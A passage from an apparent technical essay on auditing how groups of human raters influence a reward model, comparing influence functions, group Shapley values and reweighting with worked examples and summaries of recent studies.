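where u is the movement of the parameters that the influence function predicts and H_f is the Hessian of the measure. The extra term is large when the group's points all push in similar directions.

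They compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, and chose groups of similar points. Ordinary influence scores had a strong rank correlation with the real effects on one dataset of handwritten digits and almost none on the harder combinations. The new term raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. Adding the 2020 second-order term instead gave unstable results.

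The measure in these tests was average test loss, which curves as the parameters change, but a score gap may not curve. If scores are linear in the parameters, as in the three-group example, H_f is zero and the correction disappears, so group 1's estimate stays at −0.380. In a full reward model the score gap does curve somewhat, but an improvement in predicting losses may not carry over to predicting rankings.

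Heo and colleagues also used influence scores to select training data for Llama-3.1-8B, choosing 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and testing the resulting model on seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for choosing at random. With the interaction term, the average was 66.9. On grade-school mathematics, the model got 19% of the problems right when the ordinary scores were used, against 47% with random data. The researchers attribute such failures to redundancy, since the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other. Removing data is a different task from adding it, but it fails for the same reason if the auditor adds up the scores of overlapping examples.

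### Deep networks and language models

The derivation assumes that a neural network has been trained to a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop training before that point. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse Hessian doesn't exist or gives a change in the wrong direction. The usual remedy is damping, the constant λ in DataInf's formula, which adds artificial curvature in every direction. Damping makes the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates quite the same thing as retraining without the data.

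*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested how accurate the estimates are for single data points. On a tiny network that classifies irises, the researchers could compute the Hessian exactly. The estimates' rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the retraining results were themselves noisy, which made the estimates hard to judge. Estimates for groups could be more accurate than those for single points, because a group's effect stands out more from the noise, or less accurate, because removing a group is a larger change.

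More recent work has tested language models, though in ways that only partly match a rater audit. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained each model twice, once on everything and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For the test questions that only the model trained on everything got right, they checked whether the removed sentences were among the ten with the highest influence scores.

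| What the model had learned | Highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to a noun | 30% |
| Facts, from a general text collection | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

For "himself" and "herself", a simple search for matching words found relevant sentences every time. Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still related to the question. For example, a high-scoring sentence for a fact about Paris and France might mention only Paris.

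Averages over the removed sentences were more reliable than the top-ten lists. In the large majority of cases, the sentences that taught the pattern had a higher average score than the rest of the text. This is mildly encouraging for an audit of rater groups, which also sums many scores and doesn't require each one to be right. But Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length before comparing them, so their scores can't predict the size of an effect. They also trained each model with only one seed.

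Influence may be easier to estimate for rater groups in one respect. When two people disagree about the same pair of answers, the gradients of their comparisons point in exactly opposite directions, so their influence scores have opposite signs. It is harder to predict how far a preference spreads to other prompts, which depends on the features the language model has learned.

Another common test checks predictions for large subsets of the data against the results of retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from GPT-2 models retrained on 100 subsets, each containing half of the training text. For each test passage, it ranks the subsets by their summed influence scores and by the actual loss after retraining, then correlates the two rankings. Benchmarks of this kind usually draw the subsets at random. A random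 half contains about half of every group, so a method could do well on the benchmark but badly mispredict the effect of removing a whole group.

No test described here compares influence scores for real groups of raters with retraining a reward model without them.

*GUDA* (2026), a method for diffusion models, which mostly generate images, approximates a group's removal without adding up scores. It starts from the full model and uses unlearning, brief further training meant to remove the influence of one group's data. It then compares the resulting model's behavior with the full model's. Unlearning could in principle capture interactions within a group that a sum of scores leaves out. An auditor would still have to check it against retraining, since a model that has unlearned some ratings may differ from one that never trained on them.

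### Screening groups before retraining

Given this record, influence scores are best used to choose which groups to leave out first when retraining. The auditor scores every comparison once, adds up the scores by rater and then by group, and starts with the groups that have the largest totals. It makes sense to repeat this for several models trained with different seeds, because each set of scores describes only the model it came from.

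Because the scores add, random controls take almost no computation. The auditor can draw thousands of random sets of raters with the same total size as the group and see how often their summed scores are as large as the group's. In the three-group example, random sets of 500 votes have influence scores with a standard deviation of 0.032, so group 1's score of −0.380 is 12 standard deviations from zero. With real refitting, the effect was −0.794 and the standard deviation was 0.063, nearly the same ratio. Underestimation barely affects the comparison here because it shrinks the group's score and the controls by about the same factor. This won't hold for a group that supplied most of the ratings on a subject.

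An auditor shouldn't conclude from a small score alone that a group has little effect. The auditor should also retrain without a few randomly chosen groups that have small scores, and without any group that dominates a subject. These runs show whether the scores rank the groups correctly and by what factor they understate the real effects. If the real effects are about twice the scores, removing a group with a score of −0.2 could plausibly reverse a score gap of 0.3, even though the influence function alone predicts no change in the ranking.

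## How does the Shapley value divide influence among groups?

Single removals and influence scores can both miss the influence of groups that vote alike. The Shapley value avoids this problem by also counting what a group adds when some or all of the others are missing. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game, and Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019.

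### Averaging over every order

Imagine that the groups join the training data one at a time, and the auditor trains a new reward model after each arrival. A utility function v turns each model into one number, such as the score gap between A and B. A group's marginal contribution is the change in v when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of arrival. With n groups, this equals

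φ(g) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {g}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out group g, and |S| is the number of groups in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in S arrive before g.

For the example of three groups and 1,000 votes, let v be the fitted score gap, and set it to zero when there are no data. These are the gaps for every coalition:

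| Coalition | Votes (A to B) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| Group 1 | 350 to 150 | 0.847 |
| Group 2 | 120 to 180 | −0.405 |
| Group 3 | 40 to 160 | −1.386 |
| 1 and 2 | 470 to 330 | 0.354 |
| 1 and 3 | 390 to 310 | 0.230 |
| 2 and 3 | 160 to 340 | −0.754 |
| All three | 510 to 490 | 0.040 |

Three groups can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Group 1 adds | Group 2 adds | Group 3 adds |
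|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.847 | −0.494 | −0.314 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.847 | −0.190 | −0.618 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.759 | −0.405 | −0.314 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.794 | −0.405 | −0.348 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.616 | −0.190 | −1.386 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.794 | 0.633 | −1.386 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.943 | −0.175 | −0.728 |

Group 2 prefers B, but adding it to a coalition that contains only group 3 raises the gap by 0.633, because group 2's smaller majority for B dilutes group 3's larger one. This is one reason group 2's Shapley value is much closer to zero than group 3's.

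The three values add up to 0.040, the gap in the finished model. Shapley values always sum to the utility with everyone's data minus the utility with none, a property called efficiency. Single removals don't have this property. In the example, the groups add 0.794, −0.190 and −0.314 when each arrives last, for a total of 0.290.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other axioms. Symmetry means that two groups with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same value. The null player axiom gives zero to a group that never changes the utility. Additivity means that if the auditor adds two utilities, each group's values add too. The auditor can therefore calculate values for each test pair separately and then average them over any set of pairs.

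Averaging also reduces retraining noise. Suppose the gap's standard deviation between seeds is 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the auditor trains five models for each coalition. The standard error of a group's Shapley value is then 0.060, compared with 0.126 for a single removal, so group 2's value of −0.175 can be distinguished from noise, although its leave-group-out effect could not. This takes 35 training runs instead of 20. The calculation also assumes that models trained on one small group are no noisier than the others, which may be optimistic.

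### Credit for groups that vote alike

In the earlier redundancy example, A leads by 0.323, groups P and Q both favor A, and group R favors B.

| Group | Change in the gap when the group arrives last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.208 | 0.439 |
| Q | 0.208 | 0.439 |
| R | −0.524 | −0.554 |

P and Q have a combined Shapley value of 0.877 because each gets credit for the orders in which it is added before the other. Removing one group at a time had instead made R look the most influential.

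The difference is clearer if the utility is 1 when A leads and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then gives P and Q 1/2 each and R 0, while an audit that removes one group at a time gives all three 0.

Removing P would not change the ranking, even though P's Shapley value is 1/2. The value averages P's effect over training sets that mostly never existed, including one in which P supplied all the data. An auditor who wants to know what would happen to the actual model without P still has to remove P. The Shapley value is more useful for finding redundant groups like P and Q.

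### The choice of utility

The results can change completely with the utility function. Here are four utilities for the three-group example. For the last two, a model trained on no data guesses and is right half the time.

| Utility | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.943 | −0.175 | −0.728 | 0.040 |
| 1 if A leads, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on all comparisons, in points | 1.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
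| Accuracy on group 3's comparisons, in points | −50 | 10 | 10 | −30 |

A leads in every coalition that includes group 1 and in no other, so the second utility gives group 1 all the credit. Groups 2 and 3 get none, even though group 3 changed the score gap a lot.

Groups 2 and 3 tie under both accuracy utilities, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. Their values come entirely from the orders in which they arrive first and replace a guess with a lead for B, so these values depend on how the auditor treats a model with no data. The second row has the same weakness. If a model with no data counted as a tie worth 1/2, group 1 would get 0.83 and the other two −0.17 each.

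An ordinary reward model's scoring layer starts with arbitrary values, so setting the gap to zero when there is no data is only a convention. If the auditor used a starting gap of 0.3 instead, every group's value would fall by 0.1.

Shapley values also depend on the test set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that adding noise to the validation data pushes them towards zero, even when the model and training data stay the same. An auditor who measures accuracy on carelessly labelled test pairs could therefore conclude that every group has little influence. The score gap doesn't use test labels, so errors in them don't affect it.

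### Redrawing the groups

Shapley values, like the results of single removals, depend on how the auditor divides the raters. For example, the auditor could split group 3 into two identical halves, each with 20 votes for A and 80 for B, or merge groups 2 and 3.

| Division | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 2 and 3 merged | 0.821 | −0.781 together | (merged with group 2) |
| Three groups | 0.943 | −0.175 | −0.728 |
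| Group 3 split in half | 1.051 | −0.059 | −0.476 for each half |

Splitting group 3 changes no votes, but it moves the group's combined value from −0.728 to about −0.95. With two places in the order, at least one part of the group is more likely to be added early, when there are few other votes to dilute its preference. Group 1's value rises because it more often joins a coalition that strongly favors B. Group 2, which was not split, loses two thirds of its apparent influence.

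Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call the deliberate use of this loophole a "shell company attack". They had data markets in mind, where a seller might divide one dataset among several subsidiaries to collect a larger total payment. They proved that splitting increases the total payment on average if the data points are random draws from one source and each additional point adds less utility than the one before, with this decline gradually leveling off. Utility often follows this pattern in machine learning.

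In one test, they fine-tuned an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands, then divided credit for the logos it generated among the brands. Splitting each of the Google and Sprite sets into subgroups of 20 and 10 images raised those two brands' shares and lowered the others'. Google and Sprite then got more credit than Vodafone even for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

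A second test is closer to an audit of raters. Lee and colleagues predicted the progression of diabetes from the records of 442 people and grouped those people in seven ways, using every combination of sex, age band and body-mass band. For each grouping, they added up the values of the groups in each age band. Each of the three age bands was the most valuable under at least one grouping. A finding that young raters shaped a reward model most could likewise depend on whether the auditor also grouped raters by sex.

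In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) give a simple example of how a contributor can gain credit by splitting into several identities. Two contributors create a value of 1 only if both take part, so each gets 1/2. If one of them poses as two people, and all three identities are needed, each identity gets 1/3 and the impostor receives 2/3. They proved that no method can give every reported contributor its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. For preference data, this matters if one person rates under several accounts. They propose merging identities or examples when there is evidence that they are linked, before calculating any values. Similarity between examples can reveal copied data, but detecting someone who divides distinct ratings among several accounts requires other evidence, such as account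 records.

### Adding up individual values

Lee and colleagues propose the faithful group Shapley value, which is the sum of the Shapley values of the individual data points in a group. It can't depend on how anyone groups the other data points, because each point's value is calculated without using the groups. They prove that no other method meets this requirement while also satisfying versions of Shapley's four axioms that apply to a group's individual members.

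With single votes as the players, though, the log-odds utility breaks down. A coalition of one vote for A and none for B has an infinite score gap, and so does any other unanimous coalition. The auditor has to invent a rule for these cases. One option is to add m imaginary votes to each side:

v = log((a + m) / (b + m)),

where a and b are the real votes for A and B. This keeps the gap at zero when there are no data and barely changes it when there are many.

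The values then have an exact formula. The utility is log(a + m) minus log(b + m), so by additivity the auditor can treat the two terms separately. Votes for B don't affect the first term, and by symmetry the 510 votes for A share it equally. Each vote for A is therefore worth log(1 + 510/m)/510, and each vote for B is worth −log(1 + 490/m)/490. Adding these up by group gives the following values:

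| Imaginary votes per side | Gap with all the data | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 2.383 | −0.809 | −1.534 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 1.514 | −0.507 | −0.967 |

Splitting group 3 no longer changes any group's value. But going from one imaginary vote to ten cuts all three values by more than a third, even though the finished model is almost the same. The number of imaginary votes matters so much because a single vote moves the gap a lot when few others have arrived, and those early moves make up a large part of the average. The signs of the values and the order of the groups are the same in both rows, so an auditor could report those with more confidence than the sizes.

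The faithful values are also nearly proportional to each group's net votes (votes for A minus votes for B), which are 200, −60 and −120. So for a single pair of answers, the Shapley value adds little information beyond the net votes. It could be more informative in a full reward model, where comparisons on one prompt affect scores on another.

Lee and colleagues suggest instead padding small coalitions to a minimum size with uninformative data, such as real examples with shuffled labels. They also provide a faster way to estimate the group total without calculating each individual value. Even so, the number of coalitions to evaluate grows at least in proportion to the number of data points. That is manageable for the ridge regression they used on the diabetes data, but not for retraining a large reward model. Treating each rater, rather than each comparison, as a player would considerably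 reduce the number of players. But the median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, so the smallest coalitions would still contain very little data.

Summing individual values is only one way to measure a group's influence. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) defines a group's value as what it gets when it acts as a single player and everyone else remains separate. With one imaginary vote per side, group 3 gets −0.634 under this definition, while its members' values sum to −1.534. The single-player value is closer to zero because the group's votes arrive all at once, and the later ones add little to the earlier ones. This value suits questions about including or excluding a whole group, such as whether to recruit raters from a particular country. The sum suits questions about how much of the model to credit to the people in the group, whatever anyone decides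 about the others.

### Are these choices arbitrary?

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that the axioms make such values look more objective than they are. (A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on the size of the coalition.) The axioms apply once the utility is fixed, but they don't say which utility to use. Diehl and Wilson describe three choices that can change the values without changing the model trained on the full dataset:

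- What to do with coalitions too small to train on. For example, a regression with 100 variables has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, so the analyst could simplify the model or treat the coalition as having no data.
- How to scale the performance measure. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models the same way, but they can give data points different values.
- How to weigh false positives against false negatives when their real costs are uncertain.

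They tested how much these choices matter on five public datasets, three for classification and two for regression. For small coalitions, they varied the size below which a coalition counted as having no data, up to a tenth of the dataset. They scaled the Shapley values so that the average data point had a value of 1. In a credit dataset, the median point's value could shift by about 5 depending on the threshold, and some points' values by up to 15. Across all datasets and all three kinds of choice, between 2% and 5% of points could move into or out of the lowest-valued tenth, which an analyst cleaning the data might discard.

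Diehl and Wilson also tried random groups, each containing 10% of a dataset, and found that someone could choose a utility to favor a whole group without its members' gains and losses canceling out. Searching for the most favorable utility adds little work because the analyst can reuse the coalition scores already calculated. A developer who wanted to play down one group's influence could therefore try several defensible utilities and publish the most convenient one. An analyst could also favor a group by accident, because a popular software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five data points by default, which the analyst might never notice.

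These results are less of a problem for an audit of a few large groups. In the three-group example, the smallest coalition with any data has 200 comparisons, so only the empty coalition needs a special rule. But with large groups, the Shapley values again depend on how the auditor draws the groups. Valuing individuals would avoid that dependence but bring back the trouble with tiny coalitions, and I know of no version of the Shapley value that avoids both problems.

 

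Removing one group at a time avoids the problem of small coalitions because it uses only the full dataset and the full dataset minus one group. Diehl and Wilson point out that the resulting ranking also stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the performance measure. But this method still misses the influence of redundant groups.

### Measuring how much the utility matters

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, independently found the same sensitivity, and they offer a way to measure it. They valued the training points in eight datasets twice, once with accuracy as the utility and once with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. These are five of the eight results:

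| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On the credit data, two reasonable utility measures produced Shapley rankings that were closer to opposite than to identical. On the breast data, the choice of measure hardly mattered. Sensitivity to the utility measure is therefore worth checking in each audit, but it doesn't rule out the method everywhere.

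The Banzhaf value in the last column gives every coalition the same weight. Most coalitions are medium-sized, so the smallest ones affect it less than they affect the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value was more stable on all of the eight datasets except Pol. However, Banzhaf values don't add up to the total. For the three groups, they are 1.004, −0.114 and −0.666, which sum to 0.223 instead of 0.040.

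To measure robustness more generally, Tamine and colleagues plot each data point using its values under two basic utilities as coordinates. By additivity, any weighted mix of the two utilities corresponds to a direction on this plot, and the ranking under that mix is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns, pairs of points swap places in the ranking. The robustness score is the average angle the direction must turn before a chosen number of pairs have swapped, divided by the largest possible average. A score near 1 means that the ranking stays largely the same under large changes in the utility, and a score near 0 means that even small changes reorder it.

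An auditor could use the same plot for groups of raters, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. If the groups lie close to a single line through the origin, their ranking will be similar for most mixes of the two goals. If they are scattered, the auditor should report the values for each goal separately. The plot covers only mixes of the utilities the auditor included, so it can't show that a ranking would hold for every reasonable choice of utility.

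### Rebuilding coalitions from one model per source

The Shapley value normally requires a trained model for every coalition. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train only one model per data source and calculate the rest. The method applies to DPO and similar algorithms, which don't use a separate reward model.

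They train on the sources one after another. The model first learns from one source, with the original language model π₀ as the reference point. The result then becomes both the starting point and the reference point for the next source, and so on. The loss depends only on how far training moves the answers' log-probabilities from the reference. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is unique, a source therefore changes the relative log-probability of two answers by the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence. For any coalition S,

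log π_S(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σ [log π_i(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where the sum runs over the sources in S, and π_i is the model trained on source i alone. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two answers. Nine models are then enough to score all 511 coalitions of nine sources.

Real training stops before the exact optimum, so the researchers tested the formula on nine sources from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. They divided the data by where the prompts came from. Each comparison treated the highest-rated answer to a prompt as better than the lowest-rated one. They used four language models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, and trained them with IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. For coalitions of three, six and nine sources, they trained the models in three different orders and compared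 the results with the formula on 512 held-out pairs of answers.

The formula's error, measured as the average difference in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, was never more than twice the average difference between two training runs that differed only in their seeds. The effect of changing the order of the sources was also within that limit. Tests with DPO on two of the models gave similar results.

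This is good accuracy for a method that skips nearly all the training, but an error twice the size of the retraining noise can still flip a close ranking. Averaging over more seeds wouldn't remove any consistent error in the formula.

The researchers then calculated Shapley values for the nine sources. For each prompt, the original language model generated 16 answers, and the researchers used each coalition's reconstructed scores to pick one. The utility was the average score that an existing reward model gave to the chosen answers. They repeated this with three reward models and found broadly consistent values. Sources with a large positive value under one tended to have positive values under the others, and several sources contributed almost nothing. Under one of the reward models, UltraRM, the values for two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, differed clearly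 from the rest.

This study uses reward models to measure the results and does not audit the reward models themselves. The sources are collections of prompts with AI ratings, so the values don't measure the influence of human rater groups. An auditor could in principle train one language model per rater group and use the same formula, but applying the result to a pooled reward model would be a problem.

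The formula adds the score gaps that each group would produce alone, regardless of how many comparisons the group made. In the three-group example, these gaps are 0.847, −0.405 and −1.386, which sum to −0.944. B therefore leads, whereas pooling the same votes puts A ahead by 0.040. Group 3 would have the same influence with 2,000 votes as it has with 200. Splitting it into identical halves would count its preference twice and lower the sum to −2.331, so under this formula the division into groups would change the model as well as the credit. The squared loss has the same problem. Its optimal gap for each group is proportional to the group's share of votes for A minus one half, so the three groups contribute in the proportions 2, −1 and −3, and B wins again.

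Adding the groups' shifts also hides redundancy. If the utility is the score gap, each group contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which groups join, so its Shapley value is the shift it produces alone. The Shapley values would then miss that two groups that vote alike make each other's ratings redundant in a pooled model.

Tamine and colleagues compared sequential with pooled training, using only the smallest language model. The two procedures ranked 1.3% of the held-out pairs differently with three sources, 2.2% with six and 3.0% with nine. The differences in the gaps were 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as the variation between repeated runs. The large reversal in the three-group example did not appear in this comparison, perhaps because training stopped well short of the optimum.

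The test was also easy in two respects. The sources mostly contain different prompts, so they rarely disagree about the same answers, and each pair compares a prompt's best-rated answer with its worst. Rater groups that judge the same prompts and disagree would be a harder test. Before relying on reconstructed scores in an audit, it would make sense to train pooled reward models on a few coalitions of such groups and check whether the pooled models and the reconstructed scores rank the same answers first.

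## Would the rankings change if groups were weighted differently?

Removing a group counts its comparisons zero times, and ordinary training counts them once. In a reweighting audit, the auditor also tries values between and beyond those two. The auditor multiplies the loss on each comparison by a weight for the rater's group, refits the reward model and records which rankings flip. Write w_i for the weight of the group whose member made comparison i. The weighted loss is

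L_w(θ) = −Σ w_i log σ(r_θ(x_i, c_i) − r_θ(x_i, d_i)) / Σ w_i.

Giving a group a weight of 2 has the same effect as including each of its comparisons twice. Sana and colleagues divide by the total weight within each batch of training data so that larger weights don't make every parameter update larger. Every model in the audit trains on the whole dataset, so the audit avoids the tiny coalitions that cause problems for the Shapley value.

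With a single pair of answers, the fitted score gap is again the log-odds of a vote, but now of the weighted vote:

gap = log(Σ w_g a_g / Σ w_g b_g),

where a_g and b_g are group g's votes for A and for B, and the sums run over the groups.

### How far a weight has to move

In the example of three groups and 1,000 votes, A leads B by 510 to 490. If each group counts equally, A's share is the average of its shares in the three groups (70%, 40% and 20%), which is 43.3%. The log-odds gap between A and B falls from 0.040 to −0.268, so B leads.

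The auditor can also change one group's weight at a time, starting from zero, and note where the ranking flips. Let m be the group's votes for A minus its votes for B, and M the same difference for all the votes. The weighted vote is tied when the group's weight is

w* = 1 − M/m.

| Group | Votes for A minus votes for B | A loses its lead when the weight is | The group's share of the data at that point |
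|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | below 0.90 | 47.4%, down from 50% |
| 2 | −60 | above 1.33 | 36.4%, up from 30% |
| 3 | −120 | above 1.17 | 22.6%, up from 20% |

Removing either group 2 or group 3 leaves A ahead, so neither is pivotal. But B would have ranked first if the pool had included slightly more people from either group. An auditor who only removed groups would report that the ranking depends on group 1 and miss that a small increase in the weight of group 2 or group 3 would also change it.

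Influence scores work well for changes this small. Group 3's score of 0.248 means the gap falls by about 0.248 for each unit of extra weight, which puts the threshold at 1.16, close to the correct value of 1.17.

Reweighting can also reveal a group's influence when another group with the same preference masks it. In the earlier example, P and Q both favor A, R favors B, and removing any one group doesn't change the winner. Raising R's weight has the same effect on the vote as lowering P's and Q's together, and B takes the lead once R's weight more than triples. This threshold is more worrying the more plausible it is that R deserves two thirds of the say.

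A full reward model has no formula for the threshold, so the auditor has to train models at several weights and look for the sign change. As with removal, each weight needs several seeds and a random control, such as shuffling the weights among raters who made similar numbers of comparisons.

### Choosing the weights

Giving every group equal weight still involves a choice, because the result, like a Shapley value, depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Merging groups 2 and 3 makes two groups of 500 votes each, and A leads again with 51%. Splitting group 3 into identical halves instead lowers A's share to 37.5%.

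Weighting groups by population share avoids this problem. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard weight from survey research, a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The auditor must then decide which population the model should represent. The two populations below are invented.

| Target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | A's share | Score gap |
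|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool as collected | 50% | 30% | 20% | 51.0% | 0.040 |
| Equal groups | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | −0.268 |
| All adults | 55% | 25% | 20% | 52.5% | 0.100 |
| Users of the chatbot | 45% | 35% | 20% | 49.5% | −0.020 |

Even official statistics for one country can disagree enough to matter. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared a million invented Korean profiles with the country's population register. The mismatch varied threefold depending on which month's register they used, and it also changed when they used the census, which counts people where they live rather than where they are registered. For a close ranking, it makes sense to report the flip threshold along with the result for one target population, so that readers interested in another population can check whether the ranking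 would change.

Raters belong to several groups at once, and population figures for every combination of attributes are often unavailable. Survey researchers usually solve this by raking. As Pew Research Center describes it, the researcher adjusts the weights until the sexes are in the right proportion, then adjusts them again for education. The second adjustment may disturb the balance of the sexes, so the researcher repeats the cycle until every attribute matches its target.

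Suppose a pool has 100 raters, and the target is half men and half women, half younger and half older.

| Raters | In the pool | After adjusting for sex | After adjusting for age | After repeating until it settles | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 29.3 | 0.73 |
| Younger women | 20 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 1.04 |
| Older men | 20 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 1.04 |
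| Older women | 20 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 1.46 |

Both attributes now match the population, but their combinations may not. If each combination makes up a quarter of the population, younger men and older women still get too much weight. Song and Hong found the same problem on a larger scale. Raking on sex, age and province cut the largest possible error in any subgroup's share from 1.81 to 0.73 percentage points.

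Weighting each combination separately would remove the rest of the error, provided that every combination has at least one rater. Song and Hong could do this because their million profiles covered all 204 combinations. PRISM has too few participants for this when there are many attributes, since even seven attributes with three categories each make 2,187 combinations, more than the number of participants.

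The choice of attributes to weight matters more than the weighting technique. Pew Research Center found that raking was about as accurate as more complicated methods based on machine learning, and that adding political variables to the demographic ones helped more than changing the method. For chatbots, age may be a good attribute to start with. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models, and fitted a Bradley-Terry-type ranking weighted to census data. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may come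 from what people asked. The study ranked finished language models and didn't train a reward model on the votes.

### Views that nobody in the pool held

Weights can only amplify opinions that the raters expressed, so they can't represent older rural women if the pool contains none. If the pool contains three, and all of them work in software, a large weight amplifies the opinions of those three, which may differ from those of other older rural women.

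This can happen even when a panel's demographics match the population's, as in the panel Sana and colleagues built. They picked 145 PRISM participants who, as a group, resembled American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Only 56 of them came from PRISM's American sample, and 27 came from the British one. A retired Protestant in Leeds can fill a quota meant for a retired Protestant in Ohio, but may have rather different views about guns or health insurance.

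This is a familiar problem in polling. Pew Research Center cites two studies of online surveys in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the error and sometimes increased it. Weighting corrects each group's share of the sample, but not the differences between the people who sign up for online surveys and the rest of their group.

### Large weights on few raters

Unequal weights also make the result noisier, because it depends more on the people with large weights. The usual measure is the effective sample size, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

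n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

If the three groups are weighted equally, each vote counts 0.67 times in group 1, 1.11 times in group 2 and 1.67 times in group 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,148, so the effective sample size is 871. By this measure, the weighted votes are about as informative as 871 unweighted ones.

Kish's formula is only a rough guide. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, warn that it rests on very restrictive assumptions, including that opinions vary equally within every group. That assumption fails here. Group 3 gets the largest weight, but its members mostly agree, so its vote share is less noisy than an evenly divided group's would be. If the group sizes are fixed, equal weighting raises the variance of A's share by about 7%, about half of the 15% that the formula implies.

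The loss is much larger for small groups. If the auditor wants the subgroup of ten PRISM raters, who supplied 190 of the 27,172 comparisons, to count for 10% of the data, each of their comparisons needs a weight of about 14, and the effective sample size drops to about 12,100. Even that is optimistic, because the 190 comparisons come from only ten people. Each would supply about 1% of the weighted data, and a different ten might well produce different flips. An easy check is to leave out one member of the group at a time and see whether the flips remain.

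### Do neural networks respond to weights?

So far the weights have been applied to a formula, but they may affect a large neural network much less. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures a network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had mostly disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights agreed about as often as networks trained with the same class weights but different random seeds. The weights also lost their effect when the researchers trained BERT to recognize paraphrases.

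The logistic loss explains why. When a network puts the right answer far ahead, the loss on that example is close to e^(−gap), and multiplying by a weight gives

w e^(−gap) = e^(−(gap − log w)).

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the gap by log 256, or about 5.5. If the network can get every training example right, training keeps widening the gaps, so a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this behavior, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of the experiments, with similar results. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restores some of the effect, but how much the weights matter then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

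Reweighting can falsely reassure an auditor. The rankings may stay the same when a group gets five times the weight only because the network has stopped responding to weights. Deleting the group could still change the model, because the remaining data would no longer force the network to get that group's comparisons right.

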